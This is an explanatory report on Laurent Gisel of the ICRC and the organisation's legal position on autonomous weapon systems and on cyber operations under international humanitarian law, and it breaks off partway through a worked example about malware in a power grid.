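# Laurent Gisel and the ICRC's position on autonomous weapon systems

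## Who is Laurent Gisel, and which ICRC texts on autonomous weapons are his?

Laurent Gisel is a lawyer who heads the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva. The unit works on weapons, new technologies of warfare and the rules of fighting. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. Gisel has explained that request to reporters and at conferences of lawyers. The ICRC publishes most of its texts on the subject without naming an individual author, so identifying which are his takes some work.

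### The ICRC and the rules on attacks

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a neutral humanitarian organisation that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions grew out of its work. It also promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part. The ICRC cannot make this law itself; states do, through treaties and the settled practice that lawyers call customary law.

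The part of IHL that governs attacks is called "conduct of hostilities" and has three main rules. Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy military radar on a hill above a village.

- **Distinction.** The army may attack fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The radar is a military objective, because it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The houses are not. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded gains protection.
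- **Proportionality.** The radar is a lawful target, but the commander must still refrain from the strike if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the blast would bring down a row of occupied houses and the enemy hardly uses the radar, the strike is very probably unlawful.
- **Precautions.** The commander must take every feasible step to avoid civilian harm or at least keep it small: check that the object really is a radar, choose a smaller bomb, wait until the road is empty. This duty holds even where the expected harm would not be excessive.

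Some loitering munitions are autonomous weapons that circle over an area until their sensors detect an enemy radar, then dive on it. The person who launched one may not know which radar it will hit, or when. In *La peur des robots tueurs* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP published in Le Quotidien, Gisel mentioned the risk that such a munition explodes on a radar mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use.

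States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

### From Geneva attorney to head of unit

*Laurent Gisel*, a biography on the ICRC's blog, is the fullest account of his career. Gisel earned a law degree at the University of Geneva and a master's in international law at the city's Graduate Institute of International Studies. He qualified as an attorney in Geneva and worked at the administrative law court of the canton of Vaud. He joined the ICRC in 1999 and was posted to Israel and the occupied territories, Eritrea, Afghanistan, and Nepal, where he was deputy head of the delegation. From 2005 to 2008 he was diplomatic adviser to the ICRC's presidency.

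He moved to the Legal Division in 2008, where his posts included legal adviser to operations. From 2013 to 2020 he was "file holder" for the conduct of hostilities, the lawyer responsible for those rules, including how they apply in cities, in cyber operations and in outer space. Just Security's author page from those years, *Laurent Gisel*, lists him as senior legal adviser and cyber team leader, in charge of the ICRC's work on how IHL protects civilians from cyber operations. So he came to autonomous weapons from the law of targeting, and the text he has signed on them reflects that background in being mostly about distinction.

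The date of his current appointment is less certain than the rest. The Org's *Laurent Gisel*, an entry on a website of organisation charts, lists him as head of the unit since 2020. The entry is a weak source, and it places his time as a deputy head of delegation between 2008 and 2020, while the ICRC's biography groups that post with the field posts of his early career. But 2020 fits two better-attested facts. That year, his work on the conduct of hostilities file ended and Kathleen Lawand, head of the ICRC's Arms Unit since 2012, left her post.

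Gisel is in effect Lawand's successor on weapons, but his unit has a wider remit than Lawand's did. In 2014 Lawand headed the Arms Unit, and Gisel worked in the Thematic Unit, another part of the Legal Division. Neil Davison, a scientific adviser, worked for Lawand in the Arms Unit in 2014 and 2016. By February 2022 he belonged to an "Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit", according to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a workshop report for which he was rapporteur. Most likely, the ICRC combined Lawand's weapons portfolio with Gisel's work on the rules of attack at about the time Gisel took over.

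He still held the post in late 2026. Larson (2026) named him as head of the unit in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* on 25 August, and Le Quotidien did so on 18 November, the week states met in Geneva to decide whether to open negotiations.

### The autonomous weapons reports of 2014 and 2016

The ICRC held two expert meetings on autonomous weapons in the 2010s, and later writers often cite the reports from them. As far as the documents show, Gisel wrote neither report.

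The first meeting took place in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014, with representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts. The ICRC's report of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), has no named editor. The ICRC took "sole responsibility" for the summary of the discussions, while the outside speakers are responsible for their own papers. The third part, an ICRC background paper, comes with a warning that it does not necessarily represent the institution's positions. An annex lists Gisel among nine ICRC participants, as "Legal Adviser, Thematic Unit", and his attendance is his only documented part in the meeting. The Arms Unit had a more visible role. Davison chaired the session on military utility and national policy, Lawand chaired the one on ethics, and Nathalie Weizmann, a legal adviser in the unit, spoke on the law.

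Lawand also spoke publicly for the ICRC on the subject that spring. In *Autonomous weapons* (2014), an ICRC article announcing the summary report, she described the central issue as "the potential absence of human control" over identifying and attacking targets.

For the second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2016, the ICRC brought 20 states and 14 individual experts to Versoix, outside Geneva, to look at autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) again names no editor on its title pages or in its introduction. Its annex lists six people from the ICRC: Knut Dörmann, then head of the Legal Division, Lawand, Davison, the legal adviser Gilles Giacca, and two trainees, Michael Riepl and Mayank Verma. Gisel is not on the list. Lawand and Giacca between them chaired most of the sessions. Judging by who ran the meeting, the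 drafters probably came from the Arms Unit, but the safe attribution for both reports is "the ICRC".

### The proportionality report

Three months after Versoix, Gisel ran an expert meeting on proportionality in Quebec. The ICRC and Université Laval convened it jointly on 22 and 23 June 2016, with around 20 experts from 16 countries. The meeting's report, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, does carry his name, and its title page reads "prepared and edited by Laurent Gisel". The acknowledgements credit him with organising the meeting, drafting the report and preparing the background document with a colleague, Katherine Weir. The report came out in September 2018, according to L'Osservatorio's *The Principle of Proportionality in Armed Conflict*.

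Its main question is what the words of the rule mean. Nobody disputes that the rule exists, and commanders apply it daily. The treaty text, Article 51(5)(b) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), prohibits an attack expected to cause incidental civilian harm

> "which would be excessive in relation to the ..."

This comparison is difficult because lives and houses are a different kind of thing from military gain, and IHL defines neither "military advantage" nor "excessive". The report discusses each side of the comparison and then how to weigh them against each other.

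Gisel describes a narrow and a broad reading of military advantage. An ICRC commentary from 1987 limited it to gaining ground and destroying or weakening the enemy's armed forces. Later authorities would count any consequence of an attack that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's. Both readings exclude purely political, economic or psychological gains, and by one account even forcing the enemy to negotiate does not count. The advantage must also be "concrete and direct", which excludes hopes for the distant future. The odds of success matter too, because a strike that will probably miss a valuable target offers less advantage than the target's value suggests.

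A harder problem is how much of a war to consider when judging the military advantage of an attack. About ten states declared, on ratifying the Protocol, that they would judge the advantage from an attack "as a whole". The usual example is the Allied bombing of the Pas de Calais in 1944, which was meant to convince the Germans that the landing would come there. Those raids brought a great deal of advantage as part of the Normandy operation, though each brought little by itself. But judging advantage across the entire war can justify almost any strike. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a much narrower approach in the Galić case, where it examined the shelling of a football match in Dobrinja as a single incident. Although a significant number of soldiers were present, a majority of the judges found that an attack on a crowd of some 200 people, many of them children, would clearly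 be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

The experts also discussed which kinds of civilian harm count. The treaty text includes death, injury and damage to property. Illness, mental harm, economic loss and displacement are more controversial, as are "reverberating effects", the harm that follows indirectly from the first damage. The last part of the report discusses the "reasonable military commander", the person who does the weighing. Under IHL, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

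The experts did not produce a formula. Several thought military policy might protect civilians better than more legal analysis, since policy can be stricter than the law. Others answered that an army can change its policy, while the rule binds every belligerent in every conflict. Because "excessive" is hard to define, several experts wanted at least a clearer list of what should be weighed on each side. That is a modest result, but probably a realistic one for a two-day meeting whose participants attended in a personal capacity.

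As the report's editor, Gisel framed the questions and wrote up the experts' answers, so the report is not a statement of his own opinions. According to the foreword, it does not set out the ICRC's legal positions either. The experts met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids anyone to reveal who said what.

He also worked with Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity researcher, on the ICRC's 2019 study of the human cost of cyber operations. His ICRC biography lists ten blog posts, all co-authored, including two that he and Olejnik wrote about this work. None of the ten is about autonomous weapons. Eight concern cyber operations and other digital matters, one concerns urban warfare, and one concerns explosive weapons in populated areas.

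### The text on autonomous weapons that he signed

Gisel's published work on autonomous weapons under his own name is a conference paper of about nine pages. He gave the talk in November 2024 at the Bruges Colloquium, a yearly meeting on IHL, and the proceedings appeared the following year. In *Autonomous weapons systems (AWS) and the principle of distinction under IHL*, Gisel (2025) argues that distinction gives grounds for prohibiting anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to apply force directly to people.

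Even in this paper, his views are hard to separate from the ICRC's. According to a footnote, the paper draws substantially on ICRC research, in particular a position paper of October 2025, and two legal advisers, Georgia Hinds and Heidi Kandiel, contributed to it. But a notice at the front of the volume states that the opinions in the proceedings are not necessarily those of the ICRC.

The paper's wording helps a little in telling Gisel's own views from the ICRC's. When he writes "in the ICRC's view" or gives the reasoning behind "the ICRC's call", he is plainly reporting the ICRC's position. But at least once, on when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, he writes "it is submitted", a lawyer's phrase for putting forward an argument. Gisel argues that every strike is an attack that starts when the weapon is activated. He takes the idea from the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies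 several of its rules when soldiers lay a mine rather than when it explodes. If he is right, the user has to judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before switching the weapon on. This may well be the ICRC's opinion too, but one can fairly attribute it to Gisel because he argues for it in a text he signed.

### What a unit head does for an ICRC position

According to his ICRC biography, Gisel leads "the development and promotion" of the organisation's strategies on weapons, new technologies of warfare and the conduct of hostilities. In practice, a unit head directs the lawyers and technical advisers who prepare a position, then defends it in public. If the date of 2020 is right, Gisel was already in charge when the ICRC published its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021, and he would have had a good deal of influence over it, though how much is not on record. The position also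 drew on earlier work. The ICRC had first raised concerns about these weapons in 2011, and by 2016 it was using a definition, weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention", that Gisel repeated almost unchanged in Bruges.

Gisel does not sign the most visible appeals either. Larson reported that on 25 August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, issued a joint statement calling for regulation, which Gisel explained to reporters. He stressed that the ICRC was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. An official in his role presents the ICRC's policy whether or not he agrees with all of it, so his public agreement is weak evidence of his private views, though there is no sign that he disagrees. When Gisel told AFP in November that weapons aimed at people "reduce the human being to data", a remark Le Quotidien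 printed in French, he was defending a prohibition that the ICRC had adopted as an institution five years earlier.

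## What does the ICRC want banned or limited, and why?

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee and those aimed at people, and to limit all others by target, time, place and supervision. It adopted this position in 2021, but much of the groundwork dates from a March 2016 meeting in Versoix that looked closely at weapons already in service.

### A definition that includes existing weapons

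The ICRC gave the Versoix meeting a working definition based on the two critical functions, selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The definition depends on what the person does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is, so it covers a weapon that follows simple fixed rules as well as one that sets its own goals. It excludes a drone that flies itself but waits for an operator to choose the target and fire.

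The ICRC included such a wide range of weapons because they all raise the same questions: whether the weapon can select and attack targets in a way that respects IHL, whether anyone can establish who is responsible if it kills unlawfully, and whether it is ethically acceptable to let a machine select the targets. The technical speakers also saw no firm line between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency observed that people tend to call a familiar technology "automatic" and a new one "autonomous".

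Some participants objected that the definition was too broad for regulation because it included weapons that states regard as lawful. Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College similarly argued that a machine that attacks a narrowly defined target supplied by a human has not really selected anything. He said lawyers should therefore look for the particular combinations of functions that let the machine decide to kill.

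The ICRC replied that existing weapons show which limits keep a weapon lawful. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), written for a CCW meeting the following month, makes the same argument for starting with a broad definition. This is a good reason to study missile defences, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a state is unlikely to sign a ban that covers its own ships' guns. The ICRC gave a better answer in 2021, when it kept the broad definition but proposed banning only two classes of weapon within it.

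### What the weapons in service showed

The Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) protects military bases by shooting down incoming fire. At the ICRC's Versoix meeting, Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said it was developed to meet a need identified in Iraq in 2004 and had protected people and property in hundreds of attacks since 2005. A commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off at any time. While it is on, it detects, tracks, selects and fires at targets by itself. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out zones in which it may fire. Its rounds self-destruct, which reduces the danger from those that miss. The meeting heard of no reported "collateral-damage" incidents in 11 years.

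Iron Dome, an Israeli defence against short-range rockets, intercepted almost 90% of its targets, according to Ajey Lele of an Indian defence institute, though it had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Trophy, also Israeli, is mounted on tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its radar detects an incoming rocket or grenade, and if its computer calculates that the munition will hit, the system fires small metal balls to stop it. Crews normally leave it on for a whole journey. By 2016 it had been in operational use for five years, with no reported civilian casualties.

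Sentry Tech, a gun mounted on a pillbox, differs in that it targets people. Its sensors detect and identify a human target and alert a remote operator, who decides whether to fire. Because a person makes that decision, Sentry Tech falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

These figures come from the speakers themselves and are a decade old. They are also poor evidence for harder tasks, since few civilian objects resemble a mortar round in flight. Even missile defences make mistakes. One speaker cited the Patriot system, which had apparently hit friendly forces in two of 13 engagements during one period. When participants asked whether such weapons act too fast for anyone to intervene, they were told that C-RAM runs only for limited periods, which does not really answer the question.

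These weapons mostly perform one task, against objects, in a simple environment or for a short time, and often with a person watching who can stop them. The limits the ICRC proposed in 2021 closely follow these constraints.

### Three stages of control, and why predictability decides

The ICRC distinguished three stages at which people can control an autonomous weapon. During development, engineers program and test the weapon, and lawyers review it. At activation, a commander decides to use a particular weapon in a particular place. During operation, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and a person can at most supervise. So the main question was whether control during development and activation can make up for little or no control during operation.

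It can do so only if the user can foresee what the weapon will do. A soldier aiming a rifle judges the target when firing, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance, before anyone has identified the target. That judgement can be only as reliable as the prediction it is based on.

Predictability in this sense differs from reliability, which is how often a machine works as intended. A landmine may reliably explode whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but its user still can't predict whom it will kill.

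According to the ICRC, a stationary missile defence that performs one task against a limited type of target, in uncluttered surroundings and for a limited time, may well be predictable enough, but a mobile weapon that performs several tasks in a cluttered area over a long period may not be. Surroundings matter because, as Hagström explained at Versoix, every autonomous system works from a model of its environment, and its response to anything the model does not cover is unpredictable by definition.

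According to the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), IHL requires human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself at every moment. This distinction explains why the organisation does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

### The 2021 recommendations

The ICRC (2021) published its position on 12 May, asking for binding rules. Since 2015 it had urged states to agree on limits, but had left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. It also described more exactly how the weapons work. Sensors trigger a strike when something matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it is or exactly when and where the strike will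 happen.

**The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.** Its humanitarian reason is that these weapons endanger civilians and risk escalation when users cannot anticipate what will set off a strike. Its legal reason is that IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons. If nobody can explain how a weapon works, neither the lawyers who review it nor the commander who uses it can tell whether it is lawful. The ICRC gave no separate ethical reason for this ban, but it stressed that accountability requires someone to be able to explain afterwards why the weapon struck a particular person.

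The ICRC turned this into draft treaty language in 2024. Under the draft, a user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, especially what will trigger it, and to predict and limit its effects. A weapon that fails either requirement would be illegal to develop, stockpile, transfer or use.

**The ICRC wants to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons**, mainly on ethical grounds. Software has no moral agency, however advanced it is, so the ICRC reasons that if no person deliberates about a killing, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the victim's dignity. These weapons also remove the chance that a soldier will choose not to shoot even when the law allows it.

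The humanitarian and legal grounds are that people whom IHL protects, including civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers, could trigger a strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC legal paper first published in October 2025, gives examples of how hard it can be to recognise them. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. A white flag is ambiguous because France and Belgium are among the states that take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. Legal protection can also depend on motive, which no target profile captures. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as that participation lasts.

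The ethical argument also applies to some weapons that aren't aimed at people. A missile that identifies a tank by its shape will probably kill the crew, and nobody has deliberated about them either. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but calls them "most acute" where people are the target. Its distinction between the two kinds of weapon is therefore partly one of degree. The 1997 mine-ban treaty set a precedent for this distinction by outlawing anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC also thought the timing was good because in 2021 it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines.

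**Limit all the others.** The ICRC proposed four kinds of limit, to be used in combination.

- Limits on the type of target, such as allowing only "military objectives by nature", for example missiles, radars and warships. A radar stays military. A civilian truck is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it for military action, and an hour later a similar truck may be carrying refugees.
- Limits on duration, area and scale. The longer a weapon operates, the wider it roams and the more strikes it can make, the likelier it is that the user's judgement at launch has gone out of date.
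- Limits on the situation of use, such as keeping the weapon to places without civilians. The high seas far from shipping lanes would qualify, or a fenced-off military compound.
- Requirements for human supervision, so that a person can follow events, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech presenting the position as the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer gave an example of what these limits should prevent. Civilian buses shaped like troop transports trigger a weapon, which starts striking every bus over a wide area, and its user cannot stop it. The humanitarian reason for the limits is the harm to civilians, and the legal reason is that the user can no longer ensure that each strike is lawful. The ethical concern remains even if nobody aimed at civilians, because people would still die as the result of a machine's calculation.

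### Three weapons put through the test

Particular weapons make the position easier to follow. The results below apply the ICRC's criteria and are not rulings by the ICRC.

Hall called a C-RAM battery "semi-autonomous", but it meets the ICRC's definition because, once active, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Neither ban applies to it, since its user knows that a projectile on a certain kind of path will trigger it, and it does not target people. It is still subject to the limits, but it meets most of them easily because its targets are military by nature, it fires only within set zones, and an operator can shut it down.

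In 2021 the ICRC gave the absence of civilians as an example ("such as") of a limit on situations of use. The 2024 draft refers to avoiding concentrations of civilians. By 2025 the ICRC wanted to restrict these weapons to situations "where civilians or civilian objects are not present". Read strictly, that wording could rule out a C-RAM battery guarding a base inside a city, even if the battery also protected people living nearby. States negotiating a treaty would have to decide whether to allow such uses.

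The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would cover a sentry gun that fires at people without human approval, however good its sensors are. If the gun were fixed in one spot and shot at any human shape that crossed a line, it might be predictable enough to avoid the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but the anti-personnel ban would still apply. Fencing the area to keep civilians out would not exempt the gun, because soldiers inside the fence could be surrendering or wounded. The ICRC noted that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could let existing remote-controlled sentry guns apply force autonomously.

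Whether the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons covers a weapon that keeps learning after deployment depends on what it learns. The ban applies if learning can change which objects set off a strike, because the user cannot know at activation what the weapon will attack. It may not apply if the weapon learns only to fly more efficiently. A speaker at Versoix suggested a similar division, allowing learning in some functions and strictly limiting it in others, but warned that a ground robot with a tightly defined target and a free choice of route might drive through a village to reach that target.

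It is harder to tell whether the ban would cover a weapon that stopped learning before deployment. Its workings may still be opaque, and the ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. But the ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects without giving an error rate or test for it. If machine learning becomes the usual way to recognise targets, the interpretation of that standard could determine how many autonomous weapons are banned.

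### What existing law already requires

In its 2025 paper, the ICRC bases much of its position on rules that already bind states. Customary law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit. The ICRC reads this rule as covering autonomous weapons that their users cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using them to "blind firing". Even a lawful weapon can be used unlawfully, depending on where it is activated. For example, activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it.

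Under existing law, the duty to take precautions may also oblige an attacker to choose a different weapon if a feasible alternative would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike or by allowing a warning. Releasing anti-personnel autonomous weapons in swarms could also break the rule against "denial of quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors, because weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury would keep hitting soldiers who are already out of the fight.

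The proposed treaty would still add to existing law, most clearly in two places. Under that law, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. This is a grave warning, but a complete ban would need a treaty. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would also be new, at least as a flat rule, because an attacker may now strike a requisitioned truck while it takes troops to the front. The paper does not cover ethics, so the argument from human dignity is a further reason for new law, separate from the paper's legal analysis.

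By contrast, the ICRC thinks existing law already largely rules out unpredictable weapons, and the ban would make this explicit. It also believes that rigorous national reviews of new weapons should already produce many of the other limits. But states disagree about what existing rules require, and the ICRC wants a treaty partly to settle that disagreement.

The paper's firmest position is that legal duties fall on humans. States and armed groups can act only through human beings, and the treaty text expressly addresses some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can carry out technical tasks, but it cannot hold a legal duty or answer for breaking one. In the ICRC's view, whoever launches an autonomous weapon makes both the decision to attack and the judgement that the attack is lawful, although some proponents describe the weapon itself as making a "decision".

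This is why the moment of activation matters. In its paper, the ICRC repeats the argument about activation that Gisel made in Bruges, including the phrase "it is submitted", so the view is the institution's as well as his. The user's advance judgement has to remain valid across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That may be possible for a munition that searches for radars over empty desert for twenty minutes, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for one that searches for trucks over a city for a day.

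### Could a machine do better than a soldier?

The most serious argument against the ICRC's position is that machines might spare civilians whom soldiers would kill. At Versoix, a speaker recalled the battle of Fallujah in 2004, where US Marines had to tell civilians from combatants in a split second. A machine could wait longer for signs of hostility before it fired. Two speakers at the earlier expert meeting made similar points, according to the ICRC's (2014) summary. Assuming that the technology could one day comply with IHL, they said that a machine feels no fear or hatred, does not worry about its own safety and could record everything it does.

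Several participants in 2014 replied that remote control offers many of the same benefits. This answers the Fallujah example well, because the operator of a remote-controlled weapon is not in the line of fire and can also wait. The argument is weaker where the enemy jams the radio link or the threat arrives too fast for a person to react. The ICRC itself lists speed and jammed communications among the reasons armed forces want autonomy.

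The ICRC also argues that the proper comparison is between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using weapons against targets they do not specifically choose, rather than between human and machine. That seems right, since a person launches the weapon either way. But the ICRC offers no data for its claim that autonomous weapons "weaken precision and accuracy". It reasons that the user knows less about the eventual target. That loss of knowledge is real, but it is not the same as hitting the wrong target more often. A good enough sensor might mistake fewer buses for troop carriers than a tired operator watching a poor video feed. If tests showed this reliably, the duty to take precautions would arguably favour the autonomous weapon in some attacks on objects.

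Better recognition helps much less with people. Waiting longer is useful only if the machine can interpret what it then observes, and the difference between a thief and a saboteur may not be visible. The experts in 2014 thought that the software of the time could not make such judgements, and this part of the case weakens as AI improves. Greater accuracy does not weaken the objection to killing without human deliberation, because that objection does not depend on error rates.

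Maurer pointed out that the proposed rules leave armies free to use new technology to make weapons more precise or to improve human decisions. Software that recognises a tank better than a soldier does could still show it to the soldier, who would then decide whether to fire.

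## What has Gisel argued about cyber operations, and what does the ICRC say about military AI?

Gisel has published more under his own name on cyber operations than on any other new technology of war. He argues that IHL already limits them, as long as states do not read its rules too narrowly. The ICRC defines a cyber operation in war as an operation that a party directs against a computer, network or connected device through a data stream, as a means or method of warfare. The ICRC's main paper on military AI has no named author.

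### The harm that malware can do

In a 2018 ICRC blog post, *The potential human cost of cyber operations*, Gisel and Olejnik described three pieces of malicious software from 2017. WannaCry spread by itself between Windows computers and disrupted companies and public services in 150 countries. It hit 80 British health clinics and led to the cancellation of 19,000 appointments. A month later, NotPetya apparently struck Ukraine first, then spread abroad, congesting 76 ports and costing over a billion dollars. Triton could disrupt the systems that keep an industrial plant within safe limits. Nobody had yet reported a death from a cyber attack.

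The post opened a three-day meeting of technical experts in Geneva. Gisel and Olejnik wrote up the meeting the next year in *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations*. The experts thought a serious breakdown of the internet was unlikely because its core services have so much spare capacity, and many known attacks had hit precisely chosen targets. They worried more about hospitals, which were connecting more and more devices without improving security to match.

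They also saw a danger of overreaction. Spying and sabotage may begin with the same steps, so a victim may assume sabotage and hit back too hard. Others can copy and reuse malware after its release, and because attacks are difficult to trace, it is harder to hold anyone responsible.

Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020) judged in *Twenty years on*, Gisel's longest treatment of the law, that the risk of human harm from cyber operations "does not appear extremely high" on the evidence so far, but they warned that much about the most advanced military tools was unknown. Tilman Rodenhäuser is an ICRC legal adviser and Gisel's most frequent co-author. The three wrote in a personal capacity, and they usually mark which views are the ICRC's and which are their own.

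### Why IHL applies, and whether saying so legitimises cyber war

Gisel and colleagues argue that IHL applies to cyber operations even though no IHL treaty mentions them, because states write such treaties to govern future wars, including the use of weapons not yet invented. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, which would be pointless if existing law did not cover them. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice also held that IHL applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones.

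Some governments have been reluctant to affirm this. In 2020 China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Russia were among those concerned that doing so could legitimise military cyber operations. In 2019 China had told a UN working group that "the lawfulness of cyber war should not be recognized under any circumstance".

Gisel and his co-authors reply that this mixes up two bodies of law. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, and IHL governs how the parties fight once a conflict exists. A state that starts an illegal war with malware has broken the Charter even if it then follows IHL perfectly. IHL also restrains the arms race that these governments fear, because it forbids developing cyber weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

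This reply seems legally right, since few people would say that the Geneva Conventions encourage invasions. It is a weaker answer to the political worry that detailed rules make cyber war look normal. Still, it has had some success. In 2021 a UN group of government experts noted that IHL applies only in armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

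That restriction to armed conflict excludes most hostile hacking, which happens outside any war. Gisel and his co-authors think cyber operations alone could start an international armed conflict if they killed people or destroyed property. It is unsettled whether merely disabling systems could do so.

### Is it an "attack" to switch something off?

Many of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply only to "attacks", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". An act can count as violent because of its effects. For example, releasing poison gas is plainly an attack, even though it takes no physical force. States that have taken a position therefore accept that a cyber operation is an attack if it causes death, injury or physical damage. They disagree about operations that disable a system without physically damaging it.

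The ICRC also counts cyber operations designed to make a system dysfunctional as attacks. In *Cyber operations and international humanitarian law* (2019), an ICRC blog post, Gisel and Rodenhäuser wrote that such an operation against a civilian electricity or banking network is a prohibited attack.

The 2020 article gives two reasons for the ICRC's reading. First, the treaty's definition of a military objective mentions "neutralization" alongside destruction and capture, which suggests that an attack can consist of putting something out of action. Second, the rules exist to protect civilians from the effects of hostilities, and they would do this badly if they didn't apply when an army shut down a city's power. The second reason is stronger, because "neutralization" could also describe shelling a road so that the enemy can't use it, which is violent in the ordinary sense. Michael Schmitt,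 the American lawyer who edited the best-known expert manual on cyber law, is among those who reject the inference from "neutralization".

When the article appeared, states disagreed about whether a cyber operation must cause physical damage to count as an attack. Denmark's military manual requires physical damage and expressly excludes a digital "freeze" of a communication system. France counts an operation as an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, but a temporary loss counts only if the victim has to act to restore the service. Chile takes a similar view, and Guatemala and Ecuador treat loss of function as enough. The United States treats reversible or temporary effects as signs that an operation is not an attack.

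Gisel and his co-authors object that the American documents don't specify how long "temporary" lasts or who has to reverse the effects. They also point out that bombings have always counted as attacks, even when the damage could be repaired. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, air raids that struck bridges lengthwise were still attacks, although the damage was easier to repair.

The ICRC does not count every cyber operation as an attack. Spying is not one, and lawyers have traditionally said the same of jamming radio or television. For operations that are not attacks, Gisel and his co-authors rely on Article 48 of the Protocol, which requires parties to direct their "operations", a wider term than "attacks", only against military objectives. They think this forbids operations designed solely to disrupt civilians' internet service, even if nothing is disabled. But hackers may pass through a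 civilian computer to reach a military one if they leave it undamaged and working, much as commandos may cross a civilian house to reach a target behind it.

In *Wired Warfare 3.0*, Schmitt proposed that states fill the gap with a policy of refraining from operations below the threshold if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected benefit. Governments might accept this sooner than a new reading of the law, but an army can change its policy, which some of Gisel's proportionality experts saw as a weakness of policy generally.

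### Data and shared networks

A related dispute is whether civilian data counts as an "object" in the legal sense. Special rules already protect a hospital's patient records, and deleting any data is an attack if it is likely to injure someone or break a machine. Tax records, bank accounts and electoral rolls are difficult cases, because wiping them may fall outside the rules on attacks if data is not an object.

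Most of the experts behind the manual Schmitt edited thought data was not an object, because a 1987 ICRC commentary had described objects as visible and tangible. Gisel and colleagues answer that the commentary was distinguishing objects from aims and purposes, when there was no reason to consider computer files. Denmark agrees with the majority, Norway treats data as an object, and France considers content such as bank or medical data protected. The ICRC argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection. This is persuasive, since burning down a land registry is clearly an attack on a civilian object and wiping its servers can do the same harm. Gisel and colleagues call the treatment of essential data a "litmus test" for whether existing law is adequate.

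Armies send messages through the same undersea cables, satellites and routers as civilians, and military use can turn a civilian object into a lawful target. Gisel and his co-authors argue that this does not make much of the internet a target, as a loose reading would suggest, because an attacker must identify the particular router or cable that serves the enemy. Networks also reroute traffic automatically, so destroying one node may bring no definite military advantage, in which case it remains civilian. If it does become a target, the attacker must still weigh the harm to its other users.

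The links also let harm spread far from the target. But malware spreads by itself only if someone designs it to, and a designer can make it act only on specific equipment. The paper concludes that the internet's interconnection does not make the rules impossible to follow, and that a tool that escapes its user's control is unlawful.

### Malware in a power grid

The 2020 article gives the examples of a command bunker that shares its electricity supply with civilians and of intensive-care patients who die when a hospital loses power. To combine the two, suppose an army plans to cut the bunker's power with malware that opens circuit breakers but damages nothing, and the substation that supplies the bunker also supplies a hospital and a town.

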